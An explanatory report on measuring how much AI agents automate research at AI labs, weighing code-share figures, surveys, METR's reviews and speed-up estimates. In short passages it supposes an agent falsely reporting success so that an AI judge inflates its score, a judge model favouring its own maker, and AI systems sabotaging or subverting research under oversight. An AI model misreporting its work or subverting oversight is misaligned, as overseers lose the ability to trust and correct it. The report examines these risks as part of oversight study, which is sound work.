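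Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. However, Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may do better. Still, Opus 4.8 did well when it had a score to improve and badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer, so having a score probably explains much of the agents' success at Anthropic.

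People still do much of the work of creating such scores. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined how people direct research agents that create benchmarks, and found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. More kinds of safety work are getting scores, though. For example, *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gives agents 20 interpretability tasks in which they search a model for the internal feature that best matches a given concept.

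The table lists what people did in each study.

| Study | Choosing the problem | Creating the score | Judging the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Researchers chose it | Researchers built the datasets and defined the gap | Software scored each method; people threw out invalid entries and tried two methods on new data |
| Ten faults | Researchers chose the faults and the models | Researchers selected and checked the benchmarks | Software scored each method; people designed the wider tests and interpreted them |
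| Early Opus 4.8 checkpoint | Researchers chose the model and the ten faults | Researchers set up the audit and the limits on side effects | A judge model rated the responses; people compared the result with the released model |
| TasteVal | Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks | They also wrote the scoring | Software scored each submission; people confirmed suspected rule-breaking |
| Two unpublished papers | The papers' authors supplied the questions | There was no score | The papers' authors reviewed the work |

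### A demonstration is not a share

Each of these studies shows that agents can do a certain kind of work under certain conditions, but none includes a count of the rest of the team's work, which is needed to calculate the share that agents do.

The share of work led by agents would also depend on whether experiments or projects were counted. The agents in the summer study proposed 1,601 methods. Suppose Anthropic's safety researchers led another 2,000 experiments across 49 other projects over the same period. If each method counts as one experiment, agents would have led 44% of the experiments but only 2% of the 50 projects.

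The Anthropic studies were also not a representative sample of a safety team's work. The researchers picked problems that suited agents, and nearly all the experiments used small public models. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research involves many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. Success on problems with a clear score may not carry over to these tasks.

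How much these agents could do for a team therefore depends on how many of its experiments have a usable score. If agents lead 90% of the experiments that have one and 10% of the others, they lead 34% of the team's experiments when 30% have a usable score, and 66% when 70% do. Nobody seems to have published these numbers for a safety team. The studies show that agents can run long series of experiments on safety problems with a clear score, but not what share of any team's experiments they run.

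## How credible and comparable are the figures?

Most of the published figures are probably true on some reasonable reading, but the companies seldom give enough detail for outsiders to tell which one. Figures from different companies are almost never comparable. METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's evidence on automation and agreed with the company's conclusion, but thought the evidence Anthropic presented was too weak to support it.

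### What keeps a statement honest

Speakers face few consequences for getting a number wrong in an interview, because nobody checks it beforehand and few people notice a correction. After fact-checking Amodei's claim about 90% of Anthropic's code, Redwood Research advised against trusting his offhand figures much, especially where he had an incentive to mislead. Posts by individual engineers are no better evidence about a whole company, though an engineer who says AI writes all of his own code is probably right.

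A company's research post deserves more trust than one person's claim, because several people usually work on it and colleagues who know the data can object. The company may also define its numbers, as Anthropic did in a footnote for its figure of over 80% of merged lines of code. But the company chooses what to publish. If it calculated ten measures of automation and published only the five that had risen, outsiders wouldn't know.

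Companies have less room to be selective in system cards and risk reports, because they issue them repeatedly and readers can notice when a number disappears. Redwood said it believed specific, precise claims in Anthropic's system cards because more mechanisms prevent falsehoods there. Such documents also have some legal backing. Chan and colleagues note that California requires large AI developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

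A securities filing is even more trustworthy because of the legal risk, but Anthropic's isn't final. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, warns that the information "is not complete and may be changed", and Anthropic was still delaying the registration's effective date when it filed a third amendment on 17 November. Legal risk also does little to discourage vagueness, because it would be hard to sue over the 90% figure for "code contributions" if it were true on any ordinary meaning of the phrase.

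The best check is a review by outsiders who can see the underlying evidence, provided that the company doesn't control what they publish.

Anthropic's 80% figure is better than its 90% figure for judging how much code Claude writes, because Anthropic defined what the 80% counts. The 90% is not clearly defined, although it is backed by a securities filing, which is a more trustworthy kind of source than the web post that gives the 80%.

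Most people see these figures in news reports, which can change them again. The iProfesional headline *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026) translates as "Claude already carries out 26% of Anthropic's tasks." It leaves out both the people who supervise this work and the large parts of the AL3 work that Claude carries out.

### Reasons to report a high figure, and a low one

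Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell coding tools, and their own engineers' reliance on those tools is good advertising. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, cited the 80% figure and the eightfold rise in code per engineer in its case for Claude Code, which it credited with $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue. Google announced its 75% figure at a conference for its cloud business.

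Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration to the SEC for a share offering, and it published the 80% figure the same month. The timing may be a coincidence, but from then on anything it published about automation could affect what investors would pay for its shares. Amodei had also predicted the 90%, and Altman had set the deadline for OpenAI's research intern, so each had a reason to want figures that matched his forecast.

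Companies and researchers also have reasons to report less automation. AI companies' safety policies set thresholds for how much AI speeds up their research, and reaching one can commit a company to stronger safeguards or fuller reports. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic's threshold involves compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. OpenAI's is a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and that researchers may play down AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations.

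These incentives affect different numbers. Neither threshold depends on how much code AI writes, so a company can advertise a high share without triggering either one. Claims about research speed are more sensitive. Benzinga reported that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, credited Claude with a large majority of its merged code but said that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Both statements suited the company, and both can be true because research involves much more than writing code.

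By November Anthropic was less reassuring. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company telling investors it might soon meet its own definition of drastically accelerated progress due to AI. Anthropic based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, and said current models had not met the definition. It also warned that its data on the pace of development arrive late, so it might recognise an acceleration only after it had happened. These statements are more believable than a boast because they make the company look closer to danger. However, companies list possible risks in filings to investors partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

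Figures are most credible when they reflect badly on the company that published them. OpenAI gained little by reporting that its agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, and Anthropic, which presents itself as safety-minded, gained little by reporting that safety research used 6% of its research compute.

### METR's review of a survey of 16 people

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 was too good for most of the company's autonomy tests, so the argument rested mainly on an internal survey. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

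METR examined the argument in the spring, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey. The lowest answer employees could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have looked the same whether all 16 had put the chance at 1% or at 40%, though a 40% chance would have been a good reason to worry.

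The wording may also have encouraged low answers. At the start of the survey, Anthropic told employees that it was one of the main inputs for ruling in or out ASL-4, a level in the company's safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered both the wording and the small number of responses minor problems. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them nearly one time in five.

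Five of the 16 initially gave an answer above the lowest one. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be right, and METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have found out if some of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction.

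Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR concluded that the company had wrongly counted a missing response as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

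Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR also objected that AI could speed up progress dramatically without full automation. For example, agents might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people only chose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, and the model had been public for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report.

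METR shared its review with Anthropic in April and expected Anthropic to make two corrections to the report. The first was to make clear that one respondent had never answered. The second was to add the word "modest" to the description of the improvements that employees had been asked to imagine, because omitting it had made the survey result sound slightly stronger than it was. METR wrote a second version of its review on the assumption that Anthropic would make both changes.

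The survey was about what Opus 4.6 could do, so the miscount doesn't affect any of the figures for code or research. But it shows that an error can get into one of a company's more formal safety documents. METR could find the error because the claim was specific and Anthropic had shared the details of the follow-ups. An outsider with only the published sentence could not have detected it.

### When Claude rates Claude's work

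Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI models to judge how much their agents achieve, because human rating would take too long. If a person spent ten minutes rating each of the 15,000 tasks behind Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, it would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

However, a model that judges finished work may rely on the agent's own account of it. Suppose 60 of 100 coding sessions succeed, but the agent convincingly reports success in ten of the 40 failures. A judge that accepts those reports will record a success rate of 70%.

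Changing the model that rates the work can also change the results. If Anthropic used a newer Claude model to rate next year's work, it might detect contributions by agents that the old one had missed, and the index would rise even if nothing else had changed. Freezing the index's categories doesn't prevent this, but the company could have one model rate the records from both periods, in random order and with the dates removed.

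A Claude model might also favour Claude when judging. In Anthropic's test of next steps, the judge usually preferred the researcher's move when it was strong, so it doesn't always side with Claude. It could still have a slight preference that the test didn't reveal, because it knew how the sessions had turned out. Using another company's model as the judge would be a better test, particularly if outside researchers also rated a sample by hand.

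### What outsiders can check

Anthropic seems to have gone furthest in giving outsiders access. METR's spring review was a pilot under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic redact sensitive information or veto publication. Anthropic did neither, and it let METR disclose throughout that the review was under way, so people could have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

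The public version of METR's later assessment was heavily redacted. The next step is meant to be embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has promised. In Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, Anthropic is willing to bring in these evaluators on its own, but would adopt the rest of the "Pacing the Frontier" proposals only if the whole industry did. Anthropic has also promised to publish its automation measures regularly, which would at least allow comparisons over time.

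Embedded evaluators could learn a lot from a fairly small sample. They could pick 200 tasks at random, interview the people who worked on them, and rate the automation levels themselves before seeing Claude's ratings. OpenAI's and Google's figures seem to have had no comparable outside check.

### Which figures can be compared

The table sets out the main figures. "Mixed in" means that a figure probably includes some work by safety teams but doesn't separate it.

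| Figure | What is counted | Out of what | Whose work | Period | Who rated it | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, over 80% | Lines attributed to Claude | Lines merged to production | Whole company | May 2026 | Anthropic's attribution software | Mixed in |
| Anthropic, over 90% | Contributions written by Claude | Code contributions, undefined | Whole company | September 2026 | Anthropic, method unpublished | Mixed in |
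| Anthropic, 26% | Work that Claude leads (AL4) | AI research and development | Sample of staff | August 2026 | A Claude model | Mixed in |
| Anthropic, 76% | Sessions that succeed without correction | Most open-ended coding sessions | Anthropic staff | May 2026 | A Claude model | Mixed in |
| Anthropic, 30,000 | Agents working at any one time | Nothing | Main internal platform | August 2026 | Anthropic | Mixed in |
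| Anthropic, 6% | Compute for safety research | Compute for AI research and development | Whole company | One week in July 2026 | Anthropic | Yes, but only compute |
| Anthropic, 12% | Compute for safety research | Compute for research done by AI | Whole company | Same week | Anthropic | Yes, but only compute |
| Anthropic, 7.5% | Sessions mainly on front-end code | The team's Claude Code sessions | Alignment & Safety team | August 2025 | Automated analysis | Yes, only safety |
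| OpenAI, 3.1 | Agent-workdays | Human workdays | Research organisation | Mid-August 2026 | Usage records | Mixed in |
| OpenAI, 46% | Tasks finished without intervention | Two-to-four-hour tasks given to agents | Research organisation | October 2026 | OpenAI, probably with an AI classifier | Mixed in |
| Google, 75% | AI-generated code that engineers approved | New code | Whole company | April 2026 | Google, method unpublished | Very little, if any |

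The 6% and 12% are the most comparable figures, because both come from the same company and week and presumably use the same definition of safety research. News outlets had disagreed about what the 12% measured, but *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026), a Reuters report, describes it as safety's share of the research carried out by AI itself. IT之家 gives the same account, so EconoTimes's differing account is probably wrong.

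Anthropic's index can also be compared with its own earlier values, as long as the judge stays the same. Reports differ slightly on the starting point. Soni gives 1% in March, while IT之家 gives under 1% in February, but the difference hardly matters next to a rise to 26%.

The most comparable figures from different companies are Anthropic's 80% and Google's 75%. Both seem to be shares of merged code, a month apart. But Google maintains a huge amount of old software, its figure may include code that an AI completed after an engineer began typing, and the two companies may treat automatically generated files differently. The figures suggest that AI wrote most of the new code at both companies in spring 2026. They aren't precise enough to show which company relied on AI more.

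The 76% and 46% figures don't show that Claude succeeds more often than OpenAI's agents, because Anthropic grouped its sessions by how open-ended the problem was, while OpenAI grouped its tasks by how long they would take a person. A twenty-minute task can be more open-ended than a four-hour one.

### A false comparison: 30,000 agents and 3.1 workdays

Soni reported that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI's figure for the same month was 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday. The two aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's figure is a count of agents working at once, while OpenAI's is a ratio of agent to human workdays.

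If 30,000 agents run around the clock, they work 720,000 agent-hours a day, or 90,000 eight-hour agent-workdays. If 3,000 people at Anthropic use the platform, that comes to 30 agent-workdays per person per day. This is almost ten times OpenAI's ratio, and a journalist could report that Anthropic had automated its research ten times as much as OpenAI.

The figure of 3,000 users is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. Anthropic's count of 30,000 agents may include agents waiting for an experiment to finish, or automated reviewers that no particular researcher started. If 6,000 people use the platform and half the agents are waiting at any moment, the ratio falls from 30 to 7.5.

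Even a correct ratio would only compare running time, not how much work the agents did.

### Proposed standard measures

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures for tracking the automation of AI research. Five come from experiments:

- how well AI performs on research tasks
- how AI alone compares with people and with mixed teams
- how often a company's oversight catches an AI that has been told to sabotage research
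- how often models misbehave in tests
- how much less computing a given result needs each year

Staff surveys would supply two more measures, on how useful AI is and what part it plays in high-stakes decisions. Records of daily work would supply three: how researchers spend their time, how many defects turn up in AI-produced work after different amounts of review, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. The last four are the number and performance of the organisation's researchers, how it divides its compute, compute's share of research spending, and what agents may do without approval.

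The AI-written share of code is not among them. The closest substitute is probably the record of researchers' time. Software, possibly with AI's help, would sort researchers' on-screen activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI output. If a safety team's time on code fell from 40% to 5% while its time checking AI output rose from 5% to 40%, agents would very likely have taken over most of the coding. But Chan and colleagues suggest reporting the average across all researchers, which would again hide the safety teams' figures unless companies also broke it down by team.

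Compute's share of spending is easier to calculate, since companies already track what they spend on staff and compute. Suppose a safety researcher costs $2,000 a day and uses $600 of inference, the median at OpenAI in August. Inference is then 23% of the combined cost. At October's median of $2,400, it is 55%. A rise like this could mean that agents do more of the work, or only that they cost more.

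To find out whether AI helps safety research as much as capabilities research, Chan and colleagues recommend first testing AI on both kinds of task and surveying staff on both kinds of team. These are the most straightforward options, but tests measure what AI can do rather than what teams use it for, and survey results can depend heavily on wording, as METR's review shows.

Companies might also apply the same measure differently. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could collect the data with one standard method, and that governments could receive the more sensitive numbers in confidence and combine them across the industry. Combined figures would hide differences between companies but could still show safety teams separately from other teams. Most of the measures would give little warning, because they record automation that has already happened.

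### The smallest useful disclosure

A company could answer the question for its safety teams by reporting three figures from a single month, for both those teams and its other research teams: the share of merged code written by AI, the share of one-off code written by AI, and the share of experiments led by agents. It would also need to list which teams it counted as safety teams and define an experiment. To judge a ban on AI improving AI, outsiders would also want an estimate of how long the safety teams' work would have taken without agents.

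Companies that already calculate the AI-written share of their merged code could easily filter it by team. One-off code is harder to measure because people delete most of it. A company could ask 30 safety researchers to keep every script for a week and then count the lines.

For experiments, a fairly small random sample would be enough. If agents led 26% of 300 sampled experiments, the margin of sampling error would be about five percentage points, or somewhat more if many experiments came from the same few researchers. Disagreement between raters would probably be a bigger problem, so the company should publish a few examples of experiments it rated AL3 and AL4.

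An independent safety organisation, which would have no coding product or shares to sell, could do the same. If it had 20 researchers who each ran ten experiments, a couple of people could rate all 200 in a week.

Competitors would learn little from the share for safety teams, since Anthropic and Google already publish the AI-written share of code for the whole company. But either a low or a high share could be embarrassing. A low one might suggest that safety research was getting less help from agents than capabilities research, and a high one would raise the question of who checks the agents' work.

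## How much faster does the work go when agents write most of the code?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. This is much less than the tenfold gain that might be expected from AI writing 90% of the code. Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for a safety team.

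Estimates of speed can measure uplift, which is how many times more a person produces with AI than without it, or acceleration, which is how many times faster the research as a whole progresses. Acceleration is normally smaller, because research also needs chips, and an agent that saves a researcher's time doesn't make a training run finish sooner.

### Why 90% of the code is not ten times the output

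If agents write 900 of every 1,000 lines, the total is ten times what people now write. The increase over what people would have written without agents is smaller, because people who direct agents all day type much less than they used to. If they would have written 400 lines by hand, the total has grown 2.5 times.

Much of the extra code also has some value, but much less per line than the code for the main experiment. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, lists examples of code that colleagues generate but would never have written by hand, including a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

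People still have to decide what to build and check what agents produce. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, and that human code review has become a bottleneck. More attempts don't guarantee more successes. One reader replied to Kwa that easier coding let people test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

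### Amdahl's law

A rule from computing called Amdahl's law gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of working time, before agents were used, that went to the tasks they speed up, s is how many times faster those tasks become, and S is the speed-up of the whole job.

Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time writing code and agents make that part ten times faster. Then p = 0.4 and s = 10, so S = 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56. In a 40-hour week, her 16 hours of coding shrink to 1.6 and the other 24 don't change, so she finishes the week's work in 25.6 hours. Even if agents wrote the code instantly, she would still need the 24 hours, and the speed-up would be 1.67. If agents made coding ten times faster but she had to spend four extra hours checking their code, the speed-up would be 1.35.

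In this formula, p is a share of her time, so it is still 0.4 even if AI writes 90% or 100% of her code. The share of code is easy to use by mistake, and entering 0.9 would give a speed-up of 5.3, more than three times the right answer.

The overall speedup depends heavily on p, the share of the job that agents can speed up. With s still at 10, raising p to 0.6 makes the whole job 2.2 times as fast, and raising it to 0.8 makes it 3.6 times as fast. The AI researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 spent most of their time on implementation, so p was probably above 0.5 for many of them, at least if agents can also help with debugging and launching runs.

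### What eight times as much code implies

Amdahl's law holds only if a job's parts stay in fixed proportion. If every experiment still needs as much code and thought as before, a researcher who used to spend half her time coding can at most double her experiments, and therefore her code. But the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Either staff have changed how they work, for example by running ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run, or much of the extra code is padding.

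Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies for uplift. He used a standard formula from economics that lets people replace one kind of work with another:

U = M^β

M is the growth in code, β is the share of time that went to coding before AI, and U is uplift. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. The formula assumes that AI helps only with code. Uplift stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 under most plausible assumptions about how easily code can replace other work.

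That assumes a line of code is as useful as it used to be. When Kwa allowed for agents speeding up unimportant code more than important code, uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. Agents may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers' finished changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, its useful output is about 4.4 times what it was, and uplift is roughly 2.

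Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, when he thinks AI already wrote most of it. It rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, even though the newer models weren't much wordier than the older ones. He estimated an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

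Anthropic's later figure, over 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter, is much less useful for estimating the speedup. Kwa's answer was stable partly by luck, because his formulas happen to be least sensitive to how easily code replaces other work when code has grown about sevenfold. With 45 in place of 8, they give estimates from 3.7 to 12, depending on that assumption. Anthropic called the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and the same must be true of the larger figure.

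### What staff say about their own speed

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from across its research teams. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the model.

The condition about projects is sensible because it is meant to exclude the dashboards and diagrams that nobody would have built by hand. Anthropic still expected the true uplift to be "somewhat lower" because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases. It nevertheless found the overall claim plausible.

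Redwood Research found it very unlikely, at least on the most natural reading. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complains that the company published almost nothing about what the survey asked, and that "productivity" can mean several things:

- **Faster staff.** How many times faster would everyone have to work, without AI, for the company to be as well off as it is now?
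- **More staff.** How many times larger would the company have to be, without AI, to be as well off?
- **The same work.** How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI?

These can give very different answers. The invented safety researcher who tests monitors does in 40 hours what would have taken her 90 without agents, so she does the same work 2.25 times as fast. But without agents she wouldn't have run all 24 of her tests. She would have picked the most informative few, and lost less than if she had needed to run them all. Speeding up her work by a factor lower than 2.25 would therefore help her as much as the agents do.

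Redwood used the first definition to estimate what a fourfold uplift would do to AI progress. It assumed that the speed of research depends on staff and computing power in this way:

research speed = (staff speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If staff work four times as fast with the same chips, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood also assumed that research produces two thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs produce the rest. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75 times as fast. The exponents are guesses. Redwood considered staff exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and these would make overall progress about 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast, respectively.

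A rate of 1.75 is close to the doubling that Anthropic's safety policy treats as a warning sign. But Anthropic said that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If that uplift was fourfold, staff would have to be 40 times as productive, whereas Redwood thought about five times as productive would be enough. If Anthropic was right about how much uplift doubling requires, its survey was probably measuring something much weaker than a fourfold speed-up of all work.

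Redwood's own guess for staff uplift was about 1.55x, which by its formula speeds up AI progress by less than 20%. Redwood said that if it came to believe the fourfold figure, it would expect a fully automated coder in about 1.3 years instead of four.

By October, Anthropic's staff were giving even higher estimates. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

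### METR's trial with software developers

METR's trial in early 2025 is the best-known reason to distrust such answers. Open-source developers worked on a list of tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, as Kwa recounts.

That result is now out of date on speed. The developers had models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some of the slowdown came from inexperience with AI tools. Anthropic's staff have much better models and use them all day. The gap between perceived and actual speed is more likely to have lasted. METR cited its earlier research on this problem when it criticised Anthropic's survey of 16 employees in May 2026.

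METR's later trials became unreliable partly because some developers withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most, which biases the result against AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to one hour each. All ten would take 40 hours without AI and 25 with it, a speed-up of 1.6. If the developer keeps those five tasks out of the trial, METR will measure no speed-up.

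Surveys avoid this problem but still have the earlier one. Kwa says participants in METR's more recent survey of engineers and researchers reported an average uplift of about 2x. That is half the median at Anthropic, whose staff had a stronger model and perhaps more practice.

The main estimates are below. They measure different things, so an average of them would be meaningless.

| Estimate | What it describes | Period | Basis |
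|---|---|---|---|
| About 20% slower | Open-source developers' work on their own tasks | Early 2025 | METR's randomised trial |
| 4 times | Output per person at Anthropic, compared with no AI | March 2026 | Median guess of 130 research staff |
| About 1.55 times | Speed of Anthropic's staff, compared with no AI | Spring 2026 | Redwood Research's guess |
| 8 times | Lines merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | April to June 2026 | Anthropic's records |
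| About 2.5 times | Output per Anthropic researcher, from coding agents alone | April to June 2026 | Kwa's model, based on lines merged |
| Over 45 times | Code contributed per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | July to September 2026 | Anthropic's securities filing |
| About 12 times | Speed at one's own work, with the best internal model | October 2026 | Informal polls of Anthropic staff |
| About 2 times | Improvement of Anthropic's models, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | October 2026 | METR's assessment |

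Counts of code give the highest numbers, and the estimate of overall progress is among the lowest, as you would expect if research needs more than code. The estimates for individual people vary most, from 1.55 to 12. Most of that spread probably comes from people answering different questions, but some reflects better models, since Redwood wrote about Mythos Preview in the spring and the Slack polls half a year later were about a stronger model.

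### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 is the most thorough attempt so far to measure acceleration inside an AI company. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

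Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public part of the argument rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's plainer statement that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before.

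The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not in the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, so part of the apparent acceleration could be catching up.

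Unreleased models made a lasting change in the rate of progress look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with internal models included, the data no longer fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. The public models alone had allowed that explanation. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He notes that Anthropic's estimate from the same index had been about 1.7 in an earlier system card.

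### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Models can improve faster without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Agents were not running experiments then. If the rate of improvement doubled in 2026, that could likewise come from a good idea, rapid hiring or more chips.

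METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the cause. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

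If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, it has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate by itself. In Redwood's formula, that would require staff uplift of roughly four. So METR's October estimate fits the figure Anthropic's staff gave in March better than Redwood's spring guess of 1.55. This suggests that the sceptics underestimated how much AI would speed up the work by autumn. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had predicted an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. It doesn't show that the staff were right in March, since the models had improved by October and the formula is rough.

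METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this might change soon, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further.

Outsiders can't check much of this because, METR reports, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The public is left with a benchmark trend that fits anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling, and METR's statement that the hidden evidence supports roughly a doubling. That statement deserves some weight, since METR has a good record of criticising Anthropic when it disagrees, but METR also acknowledges that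 it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described this threshold as "a potential early warning" of a far more extreme speed-up. It is most concerned about progress that feeds on itself, equivalent to scaling up AI development by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year.

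Anthropic's report covered its models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

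In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in Chan and Huamani).

The disagreement is more about wording than measurement, since 1.97 is also "not yet 2". A precise threshold is hard to use when the estimate could easily be wrong by half. AI's own contribution is about 1.8 with METR's central figures for October, a little short of a doubling, but it would be 2.6 if the overall acceleration were three. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the same evidence and thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold, while Anthropic told investors in November that its current models had not.

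Anthropic's report also describes CoBench, a test of how far its models could replace its researchers. The model has to find the underlying cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, Mowshowitz reports. Anthropic thinks a model that could completely replace its research staff would score about 85%. Agents can save researchers a lot of time before they reach that score, with people still finding the causes of the hardest problems.

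### Does safety research speed up as well?

METR measured how fast models improve at tasks with a clear result, but safety research has no comparable index. For example, there is no widely used measure of how much better researchers have become at detecting deception. The surveys don't help either. Anthropic's poll of 130 people covered research teams across the company, so it may have included safety researchers, but Anthropic has not published their answers separately.

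METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. The check would have shown how much compute safety teams had, but not how much faster they worked.

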